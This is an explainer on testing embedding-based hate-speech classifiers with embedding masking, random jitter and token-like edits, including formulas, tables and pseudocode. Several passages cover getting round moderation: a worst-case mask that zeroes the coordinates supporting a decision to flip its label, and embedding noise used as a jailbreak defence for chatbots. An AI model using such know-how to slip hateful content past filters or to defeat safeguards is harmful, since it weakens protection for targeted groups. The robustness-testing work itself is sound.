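# Testing hate-speech classifiers with embedding noise: masked dimensions, random jitter and token-like edits

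## Hate-speech classifiers, text embeddings and what a noise test is for

A hate-speech classifier estimates whether a piece of text, usually a social-media post, attacks people for their religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or other group membership. Platforms use these classifiers to remove posts or to queue them for human moderators. Many classifiers first convert the post into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a language model produces to represent a token or a whole text, and then classify that list. An embedding-noise test deliberately alters the numbers and counts how often the classifier's decision changes. Testers hope this count will help predict how well the classifier will handle posts unlike those in its training data.

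### From a post to a decision

An invented post reads, "Those migrants ruin every town they move to." A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If "migrants" is split into "migr" and "ants", the post has ten tokens, including the full stop. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, called its token embedding. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, an open embedding model, each vector holds 1,024 numbers, so the post becomes a table of ten rows and 1,024 columns.

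The encoder, the model that turns text into embeddings, passes this table through a stack of layers that mix information between the rows. The vector for "they" does not depend on the rest of the post before the first layer, but after the last layer it also depends on "migrants" and "ruin".

A classifier needs one vector of fixed length, whatever the length of the post, so the next step is pooling. The simplest version averages the T output vectors, coordinate by coordinate:

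z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

There are other ways to pool the token vectors. *HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2025) uses a single vector, taken at a special classification token for BERT, an encoder model, and at the last token for models built to generate text. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) also tries the maximum of each coordinate and a weighted average with learned weights. Whatever the method, the result z is the pooled embedding. Its length ranged from 256 to 1,024 numbers across the six models compared in *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, 2026).

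The classifier head is the small model that turns z into a score. If the head is a logistic regression, it multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Suppose the total w·z + b is 0.4 for the post about migrants. The score is then 0.60, and with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags the post. The margin, the distance between the score and the threshold, is 0.10. If disturbing z lowers the total by 0.5, the score falls to about 0.475 and the classifier no longer flags the post, although its text is unchanged. A noise test repeats this procedure over many posts and many random draws.

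A threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. Vaičiukynas and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier misses hateful posts at the same rate as it flags harmless ones. Moving the threshold changes every post's margin, and therefore which posts a given amount of noise can flip.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

The encoder in this pipeline typically has hundreds of millions of parameters or more, while a logistic-regression head on a 1,024-number embedding has 1,025. A developer can freeze the encoder, leaving its weights as released, and train only the head on labelled posts. In full fine-tuning, the developer also adjusts the encoder's weights, which changes the embeddings to suit the task.

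The main reason to freeze the embedding model is that training the classifier then takes much less computation. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation classifier that the Singapore government runs on frozen OpenAI embeddings of 3,072 numbers. In a pilot, training the head took 60 seconds on a CPU. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter moderation model from Meta took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU, even with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The two scored within a point of each other on the team's own test set, but the fine-tuned model scored four points higher on a benchmark of Singlish, Singapore's local English.

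The other reason is that a company already running a large language model to answer its users can reuse that model's internal vectors, attaching a head to them to get a moderation score with no extra model call. Meyoyan and Del Corro did this on ToxicChat, a set of toxic and harmless chatbot prompts. Their best head, with 35 million parameters, reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.5, against 82.2 for a separate classifier with 780 million. The simplest version, plain pooling with a linear head, scored only 73.5.

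How much performance a classifier loses when its encoder is frozen depends on the encoder. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) studies hate speech that disparages a group through sarcasm, metaphor or coded language, without slurs, and is therefore hard to catch with word lists. The team trained each of four general-purpose embedding models in two ways, once with the encoder frozen under a two-layer head and once with everything fine-tuned. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, a collection of tweets from accounts of US extremist groups, the 7-billion-parameter model NV-Embed scored 79.8 when frozen and 81.2 when fine-tuned in macro-F1, which weights both classes equally. E5, with 560 million parameters, lost nearly seven points when frozen. On DynaHate, whose posts people wrote specifically to fool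 classifiers, even NV-Embed lost seven. A large frozen encoder can also be slow. NV-Embed processed 184 posts a second on the team's hardware, while E5 processed 1,225.

Embedding classifiers now compete with services that take a post and a written question and return an answer. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored highest on three of four hate-speech datasets, at $1.18 per thousand posts. Jev, a hosted model that picks from a list of permitted answers, cost about three cents per thousand and came close on one of them. Noise tests require access to the embedding vectors, which outside testers do not have for either model because the vendors do not disclose the models' internals.

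### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Statisticians describe the training data with a joint probability p(x, y) of posts x and labels y, and split it into p(x), how common each post is, and p(y | x), which label a given post gets. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a change in p(x) alone covariate shift and a change in p(y | x) alone concept shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) calls a change in both full shift. For hate speech, it helps to ask more concretely whether the wording, the targets, the rule behind the label or the encoder changed, because embedding noise is a much better test for some of these changes than for others.

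Wording changes as people coin new words and respell old ones. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaces an ordinary word with a recent coinage that has the same meaning. The prediction should stay the same, but six of the models changed it in more than 10% of pairs. This is the shift that noise can most plausibly imitate, because swapping a word moves the embedding without changing the correct label.

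Adding noise to embeddings cannot reproduce the effect of old words picking up new meanings. In Britain, "gammon" went from meaning ham to being a political insult. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled a lexicon of 19 words that gained a derogatory sense and kept a harmless one; their examples of this pattern include "snowflake" and "ratchet". A frozen encoder gives a sentence containing "gammon" the same embedding as it did before the insult existed, even though the right label has changed.

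Hate speech shifts to new targets and topics as the news changes. The tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus date from 2015 to 2017. When Cheremetiev and colleagues sorted its test portion by topic, the largest cluster, on race, held 1,315 tweets, while one on marriage, abortion and gay people held 101. A classifier trained on that mix has seen few posts on the smaller topic and none on topics that arose later. Posts on a new topic share vocabulary and subject, so their embeddings are probably displaced in a similar direction. Independent random noise imitates this poorly because it scatters embeddings in all directions. Shifting every embedding the same way would be closer, but the tester needs posts on the new topic to find the right direction, and could simply run the classifier on those posts instead.

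A post's correct label can change from violation to permitted speech when a platform rewrites its rules, even if the text stays the same. Meta rewrote its rules for Facebook and Instagram in January 2025. The new rules permit allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*. Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* lists other content that the rewrite allowed, including some comparisons of people to filth or disease.

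Research datasets have the same problem. Of the 135 hate-speech datasets that *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveys, 23 report no definition of hate speech, 71 adopt an earlier one and 41 state their own. Testing with noise doesn't help here, because it changes the post and keeps the label fixed, whereas a different definition can change the label of the same post.

In practice, these three kinds occur together. Paschalides and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one dataset lose up to 54 points of macro-F1 on another. They do not attribute the loss to differing definitions, because the texts and annotators also differ. *xList-Hate* (2026) adds another possible cause, the shortcuts that a classifier learns from the quirks of a single dataset.

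**Changed encoder.** The posts and the rules stay the same, but the embeddings change because the maker of the embedding model has released a new version. Tan and colleagues list as a limitation of their system that an update by OpenAI could force them to retrain and re-benchmark the head. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, use noise as a stand-in for such an update. They train a logistic-regression head on frozen embeddings of online comments, disturb the embeddings of the test comments with random noise, a push in one fixed direction or a rotation, and rescale each to length one. They also warn that real updates may cause a different sort of drift. A light revision of an encoder might move embeddings by small and fairly irregular amounts, which noise could resemble. But in a newly trained encoder, coordinate 17 need not mean what it did before, and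 if the encoder produces 768 numbers where the old one produced 1,024, the old head will not run.

### Three disturbances, and the word "adversarial"

Testers can disturb an embedding in three main ways. Dimension masking sets a random share p of the embedding's coordinates to zero or another fixed value. Jitter adds small random noise to every coordinate, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A token-like edit changes the embedding to imitate a deleted, replaced or inserted token. Published tests of toxicity classifiers, such as the one by Sahoo and colleagues, use additive noise. No published test seems to apply all three disturbances to hate speech.

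People often call both random and worst-case noise "adversarial", but only worst-case noise is chosen against the classifier. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) tests language models with independent Gaussian noise on each token embedding, and separately with a drift of all the tokens along one shared random direction. In both cases the direction is random and doesn't depend on the weaknesses of the model under test. For worst-case noise, the tester computes, usually from the gradient, which direction changes the classifier's score fastest, and applies the whole disturbance in that direction.

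The gap between random and worst-case perturbations is large because embeddings have so many coordinates. With a logistic-regression head, only movement along the weight vector w changes the score. In 1,024 dimensions, a random perturbation typically has about one thirty-second of its length in that direction, while a worst-case perturbation lies entirely along it. A classifier can therefore withstand a random perturbation and fail under a worst-case one of the same size, so calling it "robust to noise" means little unless the tester specifies which kind.

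Someone trying to get a hateful post past a filter edits the text and cannot change the embedding directly, so neither kind of noise is equivalent to a human opponent. Some of the embeddings that worst-case noise produces may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

### What makes the test attractive, and what it assumes

A noise test takes little computation. Once a developer has stored the pooled embeddings of a few thousand posts, testing a thousand noisy copies of each requires running only the head. In the system of Tan and colleagues, the embedding step handles about 250 tokens a second on one CPU and the head about 15,000. The same team also tested robustness with real text, making five copies of each post with random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case, and found that F1 fell by 1.5 points. Each of those copies needs its own pass through the encoder. New wording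 can also require human annotation, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues had three annotators label their sentences. A noise test needs no new text or labels, because each disturbed embedding inherits the label of the original.

A noise test gives the disturbed input the same label as the original, so it depends on the assumption that this label is still correct. A reader can check this for a misspelling, but a jittered embedding has no text to read.

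Small edits to hateful text often change the correct label. DynaHate's annotators altered existing posts as little as possible to flip the label, for example by negating a phrase or replacing an identity term. A classifier that gave both versions of such a post the same label would be wrong about one of them. The fine-tuned NV-Embed classifier of Cheremetiev and colleagues gave "They are stupid" a hate probability of 0.41, and the same kind of sentence about Muslims 0.68. The team reports this difference under bias, as sensitivity to the target. But if the definition of hate speech requires an attack on a protected group, changing that one word should push the sentence over the threshold. If noise moves an embedding about as far as such an edit does, and in about the same direction, a changed decision may not be an error.

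The assumption is safest when the noise moves an embedding much less than a meaningful edit does. Testers can measure how far such edits move the embedding by using real pairs of posts. Even then, a low flip rate doesn't prove that a classifier is good. In the neologism test by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, several models never changed their predictions, but most of them gave every sentence the same label.

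## Choosing where to add noise and how strong to make it

A tester can add noise to a hate-speech classifier at the token embeddings, inside the encoder's layers, or at the pooled embedding. Adding it later tests less of the classifier but requires less access to it. Strength is harder to choose because noise with the same standard deviation can be negligible for one encoder and overwhelming for another.

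### Where the noise enters

Noise on the token embeddings passes through every layer of the encoder, the pooling step and the head, so it tests the whole classifier. The tester needs the encoder's weights and code that accepts vectors in place of text, and must run every noisy copy through the whole encoder. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, use this kind of noise to defend chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers out of a model. They add noise only to the tokens the user wrote, not to the system prompt or chat template. The same restriction makes sense for embedding models that put an instruction in front of each post, since the people who write posts cannot change it.

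Noise in a hidden layer tests only what comes after that layer. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) add noise to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in every layer of a chat model. This requires open weights and hooks, which are small functions that intercept a layer's output and change it. Hidden-layer noise is a natural choice for moderation heads attached to the internal vectors of a language model that is already running.

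Noise on the pooled embedding tests only the head. It requires only the finished vector and a copy of the head, so it is the only option for classifiers built on a commercial embedding service. OpenAI's documentation, *Vector embeddings*, describes an interface that takes text and returns one vector per text, scaled to length one. Even the developers of the Singapore government's classifier, which runs on OpenAI embeddings, could not add noise to its token embeddings.

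A tester can also add noise to the encoder's output vectors just before pooling, but averaging the vectors then shrinks the noise. If each of T token vectors gets independent noise of standard deviation σ, the average has noise of σ/√T. A ten-token post ends up with three times as much noise as a ninety-token post, so short posts will look more fragile for a reason unrelated to their content.

Results from adding noise at one point in the model do not carry over to another. A classification head may tolerate a lot of noise in the pooled embedding even though the encoder moves that embedding a long way when one word is respelled. A test that adds noise to the pooled embedding cannot detect this, because the noise enters after the encoder.

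### How far a disturbance moves a unit-length embedding

Take a pooled embedding z with d coordinates and length one, and add jitter of standard deviation σ. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d terms that each average σ², so

length of the noise ≈ σ√d

With hundreds of coordinates this is close to exact. At d = 768, the length varies by only about 2.6% from draw to draw. The noise is also nearly perpendicular to z, because its component along z has a typical size of σ, a small fraction of σ√d. The embedding and the noise therefore form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with lengths 1 and σ√d. The displacement angle, which is the angle between the embedding before and after the disturbance, is

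θ ≈ arctan(σ√d)

For masking, call the masked embedding z′. The dot product of z and z′ is the sum of the squares of the surviving coordinates, and the squared length of z′ is the same sum. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle, which comes out as the length of z′. If every coordinate carries a similar share of the squared length, masking a share p leaves 1 − p of it, and

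θ ≈ arccos√(1 − p)

With d = 768, masking 10% of the coordinates rotates the embedding by arccos√0.9, or about 18°. The tangent of that angle is 1/3, so jitter produces the same rotation when σ√768 = 1/3, which gives σ ≈ 0.012. In general, masking a fraction p of the coordinates and adding jitter rotate the embedding by the same angle when σ = √(p / ((1 − p)d)).

| Displacement angle | Share masked, p | σ at d = 768 | σ at d = 3,072 |
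|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.8% | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 10° | 3.0% | 0.0064 | 0.0032 |
| 18.4° | 10% | 0.0120 | 0.0060 |
| 30° | 25% | 0.0208 | 0.0104 |
| 45° | 50% | 0.0361 | 0.0180 |

Masking moves the embedding surprisingly far at low values of p. Someone who tests 10%, 20% and 30% has skipped every angle below 18°.

Token-like edits have no such formula, and neither does noise added before the pooled embedding, because the layers in between may damp or amplify it. In both cases, the tester has to run some posts with and without the disturbance, measure the angle between each post's two pooled embeddings, and adjust the strength until the median angle reaches the target.

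Comparing σ across papers is risky because its definition varies. In the embedding-drift study by Sahoo and colleagues, σ = 0.02 turns an embedding by about 1° when σ is the total length of a push in one fixed direction, but by about 31° when σ is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on each of 896 coordinates. In tests by Hase and colleagues, raising the σ of Gaussian noise from 0.01 to 0.04 cut the success rate of one jailbreak attack on the chatbot Vicuna-13B from nearly its full 94% to zero. Noise that only stretched or shrank each token vector along its own direction needed σ between 0.2 and 1.2 for a similar effect. Most of this gap comes from how σ is defined for each type of noise. Vicuna-13B's token vectors have 5,120 coordinates, so the Gaussian noise had a total length of roughly 0.7 to 2.9, while the stretching noise had a length of about σ. Stretching also leaves a vector's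 direction unchanged, so it can't be detected by measuring the displacement angle at the token embeddings.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, a 2026 privacy paper, studies how attackers reconstruct texts from embeddings that the owner has protected with noise. It gives σ between 0.005 and 0.015 as an example of a defender's range for GTR-base, an embedding model with 768 coordinates, and warns that much larger noise makes the embeddings less useful. Noise in the example range turns a unit-length embedding by about 8° to 23°. The range was a compromise between privacy and usefulness, so it doesn't establish that a post's label still holds at 23°.

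### Uneven coordinates

The masking formula fails when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found an extreme case in the last layer of XLNet, an older language model whose token vectors have 768 coordinates. One coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. With those figures, that one coordinate accounts for almost 99% of a typical vector's squared length. The formula gives a turn of 18° when 10% of the coordinates are masked, but the vector would turn by about 2° in the nine draws out of ten that leave the large coordinate unmasked, and by about 84° in the tenth.

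The jitter formula still holds here, but the result is just as misleading. Turning this vector by 18° requires σ ≈ 2.2, nearly three times the standard deviation of the ordinary coordinates, so the noise would overwhelm nearly everything else in the vector.

The evidence is mixed on whether the large coordinates matter to the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, and the models' word predictions barely changed. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that, in most of the language models it covers, zeroing a small number of outlier coordinates cut prediction accuracy sharply, while zeroing as many ordinary ones did not. A tester can't assume either result for a new encoder, and should check how zeroing the largest coordinates affects the classification head's predictions.

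### Embeddings that crowd together

In many encoders, the embeddings of unrelated texts point in similar directions. The angle formulas still hold, but whether a turn is large depends on the angle between unrelated texts. An 18° turn is small if unrelated texts are 90° apart, but very large if they are 5° apart.

The crowding also determines how much each coordinate varies between texts. Let c be the average cosine between the embeddings of random pairs of texts. For unit-length vectors, c equals the squared length of the mean embedding. The remaining 1 − c is the average squared distance from that mean, and spreading it over d coordinates gives a typical standard deviation per coordinate of

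s ≈ √((1 − c)/d)

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured c and the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate for 19 encoders. The table covers five of these encoders. The last two columns follow from the formulas above, with d = 1,024 for multilingual-E5-large and 768 for the others.

| Encoder | Average cosine, c | Variance in one coordinate | s | σ/s at an 18° turn |
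|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.3% | 0.030 | 0.4 |
| multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 | 0.2% | 0.017 | 0.6 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.907 | 10.1% | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.002 | about 5 |

Crowding and unevenness are different problems. The embeddings from multilingual-E5-large are crowded, with unrelated texts about 45° apart, but no single coordinate dominates the variance. In most encoders trained specifically to produce embeddings, variance was spread fairly evenly across coordinates, so the masking formula is probably a decent guide for them. This measure misses a coordinate that is large but nearly constant across texts, so each coordinate's share of squared length is worth checking too.

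Token embeddings also point in similar directions. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between token embeddings in Sentence-T5-base. The tester therefore needs to measure s separately on token embeddings instead of reusing the value from pooled embeddings.

Even after allowing for crowding, two changes to an embedding at the same angle can affect the classifier's score by different amounts. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that, in the 4,096-dimensional embeddings of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, about 28 directions hold 90% of the power to separate toxic from safe texts. Evenly spread noise puts under 1% of its squared length into those directions. An edit that changes how toxic a post is could put in much more, and so shift the score much further at the same angle.

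### What a standardised head receives

Many developers standardise the embedding before training the head. For each coordinate, they subtract the mean μ over the training posts and divide by the standard deviation s:

x = (z − μ)/s

If each embedding feature z is standardized to x = (z − m)/s, adding jitter ε to z changes the classifier head's input to x + ε/s. The mean m doesn't affect the noise, which reaches the head with standard deviation σ/s. If s = 0.01, jitter with σ = 0.02 adds noise of two standard deviations to every feature, so four-fifths of each feature's variance is noise. At d = 768, the same jitter rotates a unit-length embedding by about 29°, which sounds moderate. Reading 0.02 as a 2% disturbance would badly underestimate its effect, although decisions need not be random at this strength, because the head sums hundreds of features and some of the noise cancels.

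Standardising features can make a classifier more fragile by changing how weight penalties affect training. Without a penalty, it makes no difference, because a logistic regression on standardised features is equivalent to one on the raw coordinates with weights w/s, where s is each coordinate's standard deviation. But developers usually penalise large weights, which on raw features limits how much the classifier relies on coordinates that hardly vary. Standardising removes that limit, and jitter of a fixed σ is largest relative to the normal variation of those same coordinates. A tester who wants to disturb every feature equally can set the noise on each coordinate in proportion to its s.

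The effect of masking a dimension depends on whether it is set to zero before or after standardisation. Zero is the dimension's mean after standardisation, but a value zeroed beforehand reaches the classifier head as −μ/s, where μ and s are the dimension's mean and standard deviation. If the encoder's embeddings are tightly clustered, that may be several standard deviations from the mean.

### Rescaling to unit length

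Jitter makes a unit-length embedding longer, because the noise is perpendicular to it. The new length is √(1 + σ²d), or 1.054 when the noise turns the embedding by 18°. Masking 10% of the coordinates shortens the embedding to 0.949. Dropout, as Fornasiere and colleagues apply it, also divides the surviving coordinates by 1 − p, which brings the length to 1.054. With this rescaling, masking matches jitter in both angle and length.

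If the live classifier's head receives only unit-length vectors, the test should rescale the vectors to unit length after adding noise. Otherwise, some decisions may change because of vector lengths that the head would never receive in use. Rescaling does not change the angle between the original and noisy vectors. OpenAI also advises developers who shorten its embeddings by hand to rescale them afterward.

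In crowded encoders, however, rescaling has a side effect. It shrinks the original part of the embedding along with the noise, to 95% of its size at 18° and 71% at 45°. When most of the original embedding lies along a direction that all texts share, this shrinkage moves every post the same way. For an encoder as crowded as ELECTRA-base, a typical coordinate shifts by about 0.16 standard deviations at 18° and 0.9 at 45°. A head that standardises with the old means does not cancel this shift, which can push most posts towards the same label. If nearly all the changed decisions switch to the same label, rescaling is a likely cause.

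Some encoders produce vectors of varying length L, which the pipeline later rescales. Noise added before rescaling rotates the embedding by arctan(σ√d / L), so a fixed σ disturbs short vectors more than long ones. Noise added after rescaling affects all posts equally. The two methods give the same test if the tester multiplies σ by each vector's L when adding noise before rescaling, and rescales again when adding it after.

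### Choosing a range of strengths

Testers learn little from a single noise strength, so they should use a range that runs from no visible effect to the point where the embedding is no longer usable. Fornasiere and colleagues set such a range separately for each of eight language models. To find the lower bound, they disturbed one of two sentences, asked the model which one it was, and took the last strength at which accuracy stayed at chance. For the upper bound, they asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals, and took the last strength at which the model still got at least 95% right. They then divided the interval into ten equal steps, giving eleven strengths.

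The upper bounds for σ ranged from 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B to 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, a factor of almost 70, while those for dropout ranged only from 0.46 to 0.86. The likely reason is that dropout removes a fraction of the activations regardless of their size, whereas σ sets an absolute amount of noise and activation sizes differ between models. A range for σ will therefore not carry over to another encoder, though a masking range may do so roughly.

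For a hate-speech classifier, the procedure could go like this:

1. Embed about a thousand posts exactly as the live system does, and measure c, s and the largest coordinates' shares of squared length. Use the live instruction as well. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, scored how evenly embeddings fill their space, from 0 to 1. The model gte-Qwen2 scored 0.005 with classification instructions and 0.078 with instructions for judging similarity.
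2. For the lower end, raise the strength from near zero and take the last value at which no decisions change.
3. For the upper end, train a second head on an easy label unrelated to hate, such as sport against politics, and take the last strength at which it keeps 95% accuracy. Using the hate-speech head itself would give a fragile classifier a gentler test than a sturdy one.
4. Space the strengths evenly by displacement angle, and convert each angle to p and σ.
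5. Measure the angles that the disturbances actually produce. If they vary widely between draws at one value of p, a few coordinates probably dominate.

The upper end of the masking range may be very high. Tsukagoshi and Sasano cut the embeddings of two large models from 3,584 and 4,096 coordinates to 8, and average performance on five classification tasks, including toxic-comment classification, hardly fell. The smaller E5-large lost accuracy steadily as coordinates were removed. But that study trained a new logistic regression on the shortened embeddings. A noise test keeps the original classification head and sets the masked coordinates to zero, so accuracy should start to fall with fewer coordinates masked.

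An upper limit set this way may be well above the stricter limit, which is how far label-changing edits move the embedding. Retraining the encoder also requires a new range. Fornasiere and colleagues found that the lower bound for dropout in Olmo3.1-32B rose from 0.06 in the base version to 0.26 in the final one.

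## Masking embedding dimensions

To mask a share p of an embedding's coordinates, the tester draws a mask value mᵢ for each coordinate i, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and computes

z′ᵢ = mᵢzᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)fᵢ

where fᵢ is a filler value, usually zero. Many implementations also stretch the surviving values to make up for the missing ones. The pseudocode covers both versions:

```
function mask(z, p, f, rescale):
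    for each coordinate i:
        if random() < p:                  # uniform between 0 and 1
            z'[i] = f[i]
        else if rescale:
            z'[i] = f[i] + (z[i] - f[i]) / (1 - p)
        else:
            z'[i] = z[i]
    return z'
```

Because the draws are independent, the number of masked coordinates varies. With 768 coordinates and p = 0.1, it is about 77, give or take 8. A tester who wants exactly 77 can mask 77 coordinates chosen at random, but this makes little difference to the results.

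### From training aid to test

Masking became popular as a way to train neural networks. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) aimed to stop large networks from overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training data. The method switched off a different random set of units for each training example, so that no unit depended on particular others to correct its mistakes. After training, all the units stay on. Dropout cut a standard network's error on handwritten digits from 1.60% to 1.35%. The relative improvement was smaller on Reuters news articles, where the error fell from 31.05% to 29.62%. The paper uses p for the probability of keeping a unit, so its p = 0.8 corresponds to p = 0.2 here.

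Dropout zeroes scattered cells in a table of token embeddings, so coordinate 17 may be zeroed for "migrants" but not for "ruin". Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach*, zeroed whole columns instead, so that every token loses the same coordinates. They used this "feature cutoff" while fine-tuning the RoBERTa encoder, and penalised the model when its predictions for the intact and cut versions of a sentence differed.

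In *HiddenCut*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) moved the cuts into the encoder's hidden layers, zeroing the entire vectors of several neighbouring tokens. They argued that a model can often infer randomly dropped units from the units around them, so scattered dropout removes less information than it seems to. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-base averaged 86.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.0 with feature cutoff and 87.8 with HiddenCut. Accuracy rose more, from 84.6% to 87.8%, on film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment.

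Dropout can also supply the training signal for the encoder itself. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) passed each sentence through the encoder twice with different dropout masks, then trained the encoder to pull the two embeddings together and push other sentences away. The correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity was 82.5 with 10% dropout, 71.1 with none and 71.0 with 50%. Using the same mask for both passes made the two embeddings identical, and the correlation fell to 43.6. Deleting a word to create the pair gave 75.9, which hints that light dropout disturbs meaning less than losing a word does. An encoder trained to ignore mild dropout in its own layers may do well on a test that masks there without being any better at recognising hate speech.

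The head's weights adapt to the masks in training but stay fixed in a test. Wrong labels also matter more in a test. Shen and colleagues assume that a cut sentence roughly keeps its meaning, and therefore its label, but *HiddenCut* objects that cutting the input can remove the clue that decides the label. A few such examples do little harm in training, but in a test each one may wrongly count as a classifier error.

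### The effect on a linear score

The post about migrants had a total w·z + b of 0.4, which gave a score of 0.60. Suppose that its coordinates contribute Σwᵢzᵢ = 0.9 and that b = −0.5. With zero as the filler, each contribution survives with probability 1 − p, while b always survives. The expected total is therefore

(1 − p)Σwᵢzᵢ + b

At p = 0.5 this is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, which gives a score of 0.49, just below the threshold. On average, this post crosses the threshold once p exceeds 0.44. As p approaches 1, every post's total approaches b. A head with a negative b therefore tends towards "not hateful" whatever the posts contain, so flagged posts lose their flags and unflagged posts mostly stay unflagged.

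Dividing the surviving coordinates by 1 − p removes the drift. Each contribution is now multiplied by mᵢ/(1 − p), which has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), so the expected total stays at 0.4. The draws are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of the total = p/(1 − p) × Σwᵢ²zᵢ²

The flip rate depends on the individual contributions that sum to 0.9. If there are 768 of them, some positive and some negative, each about 0.02 in magnitude, then Σwᵢ²zᵢ² is about 0.31. The table gives the results at p = 0.5, using a normal approximation. The middle row is for a pipeline that rescales the masked embedding to unit length, which multiplies the surviving coordinates by about 1/√(1 − p).

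| Treatment of surviving coordinates | Expected total | Standard deviation | Share of masks that flip the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | −0.05 | 0.28 | 57% |
| Rescaled to unit length | 0.14 | 0.39 | 36% |
| Divided by 1 − p | 0.40 | 0.55 | 24% |

All three rows use the same post, head and masks. A published flip rate for masking is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which treatment the tester used. Dividing by 1 − p is the best choice for a head that accepts vectors of any length, because the other two treatments mix the effect of lost information with a drift towards b.

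If all 768 coordinates contributed equally to the 0.9, the standard deviation would be only 0.03 and the decision would almost never flip. If one coordinate supplied the whole 0.9, the decision would flip in half the draws. So masking mainly measures how concentrated the evidence is and how much of it cancels out.

A mask chosen to change the classifier's decision does far more damage than a random one. For a linear head, the tester sorts the contributions wᵢzᵢ and zeroes the coordinates that most support the current decision. In the example with contributions of about 0.02, zeroing 21 coordinates with positive contributions, or 2.7% of the total, flips the post's label. This idea is older than dropout, and Srivastava and colleagues cite 2006 work by Globerson and Roweis on classifiers built to withstand an adversary who deletes up to a fixed number of features at test time.

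The variance formula also shows which heads will do well under random masking. Srivastava and colleagues prove that applying dropout to the inputs of a linear regression is equivalent, on average, to ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. In the notation used here, the penalty is p/(1 − p) times the sum of wᵢ²zᵢ² over all coordinates and training examples, which is the masking variance summed over the training set. A head trained with a strong weight penalty will therefore tend to have low variance under masking, though its margins may also shrink.

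### Zero or the training mean

When an encoder's embeddings are crowded into a small region, zero can be far from a coordinate's usual value. The alternative to zeroing is to replace each masked coordinate with its mean μᵢ over the training posts. This removes the post's deviation from the mean in that coordinate but keeps the part common to all posts.

Replacing masked dimensions with their training means, without rescaling, moves the expected total towards w·μ + b, the total for the average training embedding, whereas replacing them with zeros moves it towards b. If the mask is applied after standardisation, the two methods are the same because each dimension's mean is zero.

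Filling with the mean also moves the embedding less than zeroing does at the same p. Zeroing moves a unit-length embedding by about √p, while filling with the mean moves it by about √(p(1 − c)), where c is the average cosine between unrelated texts. Filling with the mean therefore moves the embedding 54% as far as zeroing for multilingual-E5-large (c = 0.707) and 30% as far for ELECTRA-base. A comparison of the two fillers should match their displacement angles, or the mean will look safer simply because it moves the embedding less.

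Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted coordinates instead of replacing them with a filler value. They reasoned that zeroing would affect some coordinates more than others because their usual values differ so much. With a frozen linear head, deletion doesn't avoid this problem, because removing a coordinate and its weight gives the same total as setting the coordinate to zero. The mean is the better default filler for raw embeddings, and a second run with zeros shows how much the choice of filler matters.

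### Which coordinates, and for which posts

In most encoders the order of the coordinates has no meaning, so masking a contiguous block should do about as much damage as masking a scattered set. Takeshita and colleagues got very similar curves whether they removed the last coordinates or random ones. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found the same for gte-Qwen2 unless they kept very few coordinates. Their classification score was 87.11 with the first 64 coordinates and 86.84 with 64 random ones, but 76.34 with the first two and 72.87 with two random ones.

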